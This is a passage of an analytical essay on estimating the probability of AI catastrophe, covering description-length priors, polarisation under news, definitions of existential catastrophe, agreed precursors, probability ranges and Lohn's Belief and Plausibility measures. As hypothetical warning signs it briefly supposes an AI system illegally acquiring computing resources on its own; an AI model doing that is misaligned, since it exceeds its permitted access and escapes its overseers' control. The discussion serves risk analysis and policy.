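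Two languages can differ only so much in how long they make a hypothesis, because any general-purpose language can run programs written in another if you first give it a translator. The shortest version of a hypothesis in one language therefore can't exceed the shortest version in another by more than the translator's length, a result called the invariance theorem. If the translators in both directions are 100 bits long, changing language can lengthen or shorten any hypothesis by at most 100 bits. But it could lengthen one hypothesis by 100 bits and shorten its rival by 100, which would shift the odds between them by 200 bits.

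The essay cites this limit to show that P(doom) can't be just anything, but in practice the limit rules out very little. Moving from 1% to 99% takes only 13.3 bits, while 100 binary digits is roughly what a computer uses to store a twelve-letter word, and a translator for a real programming language would be far longer. However, a loose limit doesn't show that reasonable languages differ this much. The essay says only that "perhaps" doom is simple in Yudkowsky's language and safety is simple in Bostrom's, and it doesn't write either view as a program.

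Even a small difference in description length could matter. Suppose one family of models gives catastrophe a 50% chance and another gives it 1%. If the pessimistic family is five binary digits shorter, it gets prior odds of 32 to 1, and the overall estimate is 48.5%. If the optimistic family is five digits shorter, the estimate is 2.5%. Shared evidence favoring the optimistic family by 1,024 to 1 would reduce these estimates to 2.5% and 1.0%, but few observations about AI are nearly that strong.

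Moderate models would also narrow the gap. If a third family gives doom a 10% chance and has half the total weight in both languages, the original estimates become 29% and 6%. The author replies that changing language would shift the moderate models' weights too. But the theorem assumes that two families have nearly all the weight, and putting moderate models into those families would bring the families' estimates closer together.

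In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg gives further reasons to doubt that simplicity can settle the matter. The difference per observation between two fixed languages shrinks as the data grow. But for one particular sequence of observations, such as the history of AI, a person who is free to choose the languages can make the difference as large as they like. Also, no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly. Sterkenburg thinks arguments for preferring one language look "suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", meaning assumptions about what the world is like.

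Sterkenburg's chapter also counts against one of the author's stronger claims. In a footnote, the author imagines people whose frameworks give each other's mechanisms a probability of zero, and cites Nielsen and Stewart's result that such people can polarise permanently. But Solomonoff's prior gives a probability above zero to every hypothesis that a computer can express, whatever the language. Sterkenburg explains that a reasoner with such a prior will almost certainly come to predict correctly if a computable process generates the data. Two such reasoners would then eventually make the same predictions, though possibly long after 2100.

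### News that moves people apart

The next example is an AI model that finds many previously unknown security flaws. Like Dana, a person with the pessimistic framework becomes more worried, while a person with the optimistic framework, like Omar, sees a useful warning and becomes less worried.

The essay treats the gap between the two people as a random walk, which each piece of news either widens or narrows. Suppose the gap starts at eight bits and each piece of news changes it by one bit. If 60% of the news widens the gap, they have a 4% chance of ever agreeing. If 40% widens it, they will agree after 40 pieces of news on average, and if 49% does, after 400. The essay describes the wait as growing "superexponentially" as the share approaches half, but in a simple walk like this one it grows much more slowly, doubling each time the share's distance from 50% halves.

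The author doesn't estimate what share of real news widens the gap, so we can't use the model to predict how long agreement will take. The model is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the dangerous and safe accounts fit the evidence equally well. If both accounts predicted the security flaws equally well, the news would give nobody a reason to favour one over the other. If the two people do react, each must think the news is evidence for one account over the other. They disagree about whether governments respond to warnings, which researchers can study.

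### A loss that never ends

One common definition of existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's potential, meaning that after some date humanity never recovers. No finite stretch of history can confirm such a loss, because recovery could always begin the following year. The author concludes that any rule that reads part of a simulated future and labels that future "doom" or "not doom" must get some futures wrong. A rule that makes fewer errors must be longer, and neither computation nor data can supply the extra digits.

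But people can give a probability to a claim they could never verify. For example, no number of tosses could confirm that a fair coin will, after some toss, never land tails again, yet the probability of this is zero. The claim that a loss is permanent has the same form.

The guaranteed error can also be tiny. By the author's reasoning, each digit added to the rule can halve the minimum error, so a 100-digit rule could have a minimum error as low as one in 10<sup>30</sup>. An error that small would make no difference to a dispute between 0.12% and 20%.

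A definition with a deadline and a death toll avoids the problem. For example, anyone alive in 2101 could check whether AI had killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The 2023 adversarial collaboration's definition, which included a collapse lasting a million years, also avoids it mathematically, though confirming such a collapse would take a million years. The author applies the theorem only to open-ended definitions, so it doesn't cover most of the survey questions discussed above. The earlier steps still apply to those questions, because an event can be precisely defined and still hard to predict.

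Defining catastrophe by a death toll leaves out futures in which most people survive but permanently lose control. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers other definitions, including one based on a loss of expected value. Such a loss could happen on a particular date, so people could identify it without waiting forever. But expected value depends on probabilities, so two people with different priors could disagree about whether the catastrophe had already happened.

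### Agreeing on warning signs in advance

The author mainly proposes that opponents agree on a precursor, an observable event that must come before any catastrophe. One example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of computing resources illegally and on its own. Both sides would also have to agree in advance whether the event should raise or lower their estimates. The author thinks rival companies and commentators could do this for specific tests without waiting for governments.

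Agreeing on which way the evidence points isn't enough to close the gap. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% and a concerned person at 20% both accept that catastrophe requires this precursor. The sceptic thinks the precursor has a 1% chance of happening in a world without catastrophe, and the concerned person thinks 20%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1 for the sceptic and 5 to 1 for the concerned person. Their estimates rise to 11% and 56%, and the gap falls from 7.7 bits to 3.4. They converge only because the event surprised the sceptic more, as the economic explosion surprised Ann more than Ben.

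It may also be hard to find an event that must come before every kind of AI catastrophe. For example, people could use an obedient AI to make a deadly virus without the AI stealing anything. The best crux from the 2023 collaboration resembled a precursor, but it was expected to reduce disagreement by only about 5%, and concerned participants didn't all agree on whether it should raise or lower their estimates.

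Governments can use an agreed precursor to trigger a response even if nobody agrees on P(doom). A regulator could decide now to halt certain kinds of training if an AI system steals computing power. But the precursor might come only days before the catastrophe, and companies would have an incentive to argue that an incident didn't meet the definition. Officials might also take a long period without a precursor as proof of safety when the dangerous systems didn't exist yet.

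### Giving a range

Another option is to report the whole range that the evidence leaves open. A draft post, *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, begins with a coin of unknown bias. After three heads in a row, someone who started out thinking every bias equally likely should give the next toss an 80% chance of heads. They need to remember more than the 80%, because they also need to know how much the next toss should change their estimate. Someone who reached 80% after 3,000 tosses should hardly change theirs.

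The post then turns to whether a range also makes sense for P(doom), using the hypothetical example of Harriet, who can't decide between several models of the world. Suppose she gives equal weight to one model in which the probability of doom is 1% and another in which it is 50%. Her overall probability is 25.5%, and the range shows how far it could move if she learned which model was right. The range would help a research funder, who needs to know whether more information could change the answer.

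A range is less useful to someone who has to choose now. Suppose a safety rule would prevent the catastrophe and costs 5% as much as the catastrophe would. The rule is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. A range of 10% to 50% therefore supports the rule, but a range of 1% to 50% doesn't show whether to adopt it. An official could act on the highest figure or on the midpoint, but either choice weights the models, which the range was supposed to avoid. Bostrom's method of finding the best policy for each value of P(doom) at least shows the probability at which the best policy changes.

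The width of the range also depends on which frameworks people allow. The author wants them to be "reasonable" but doesn't provide a test for this. If every framework counts, the range runs from 0% to 100%.

### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes using two numbers based on the evidence for and against a claim. For example, suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides alone, the probability of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But only one side definitely has a star, so your "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers measures your ignorance, and if you had seen every side, both would equal the probability.

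Lohn divides an expert's opinion about AI catastrophe into certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to 100%. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An expert whose numbers are 25%, 75% and 0% would therefore give a probability of 25%, as would one whose numbers are 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. But the first expert thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring, while the second thinks there is hardly any evidence. Plausibility, which is the first number plus ignorance, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

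Lohn applies this to the 2023 collaboration, in which the groups' starting medians were 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could mathematically have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics could have been 49.95% certain that there would be no catastrophe and the concerned group only 0.15% certain, with ignorance making up the rest. They would then have disagreed only about how strong the case for safety was and how much was unknown. The participants' explanations suggest that their Beliefs differed too, but the organisers didn't ask the questions that would have shown by how much.

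The conversion to a single probability still depends on a prior. Lohn's formula in effect assumes that the unseen sides of the die resemble the seen ones. If you instead gave each unseen side an even chance of having a star, the probability of rolling a star would be 42%. Treating the second expert's ignorance the same way would raise that expert's probability from 25% to almost 50%.

Combining opinions is even harder. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The combined result depends on how much of the remaining 85% and 80% is disbelief in catastrophe and how much is ignorance, and on how the analyst handles conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and rescales what remains, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling is similar to averaging and suits experts who have read the same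 evidence.

| What the rest of each opinion means | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts are only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts are only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

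The same two starting numbers can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming and accepts that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. He recommends the method mainly as a clearer way to think and talk about risk.

Lohn advises continuing to ask experts for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe. An official could then tell whether an expert's low estimate comes from evidence of safety or from a lack of evidence of danger. In the second case, funding research might be wiser than relaxing. But almost any unfamiliar technology could have a high Plausibility of disaster, so an official with a limited budget would still need something like a probability to decide which danger to address first.
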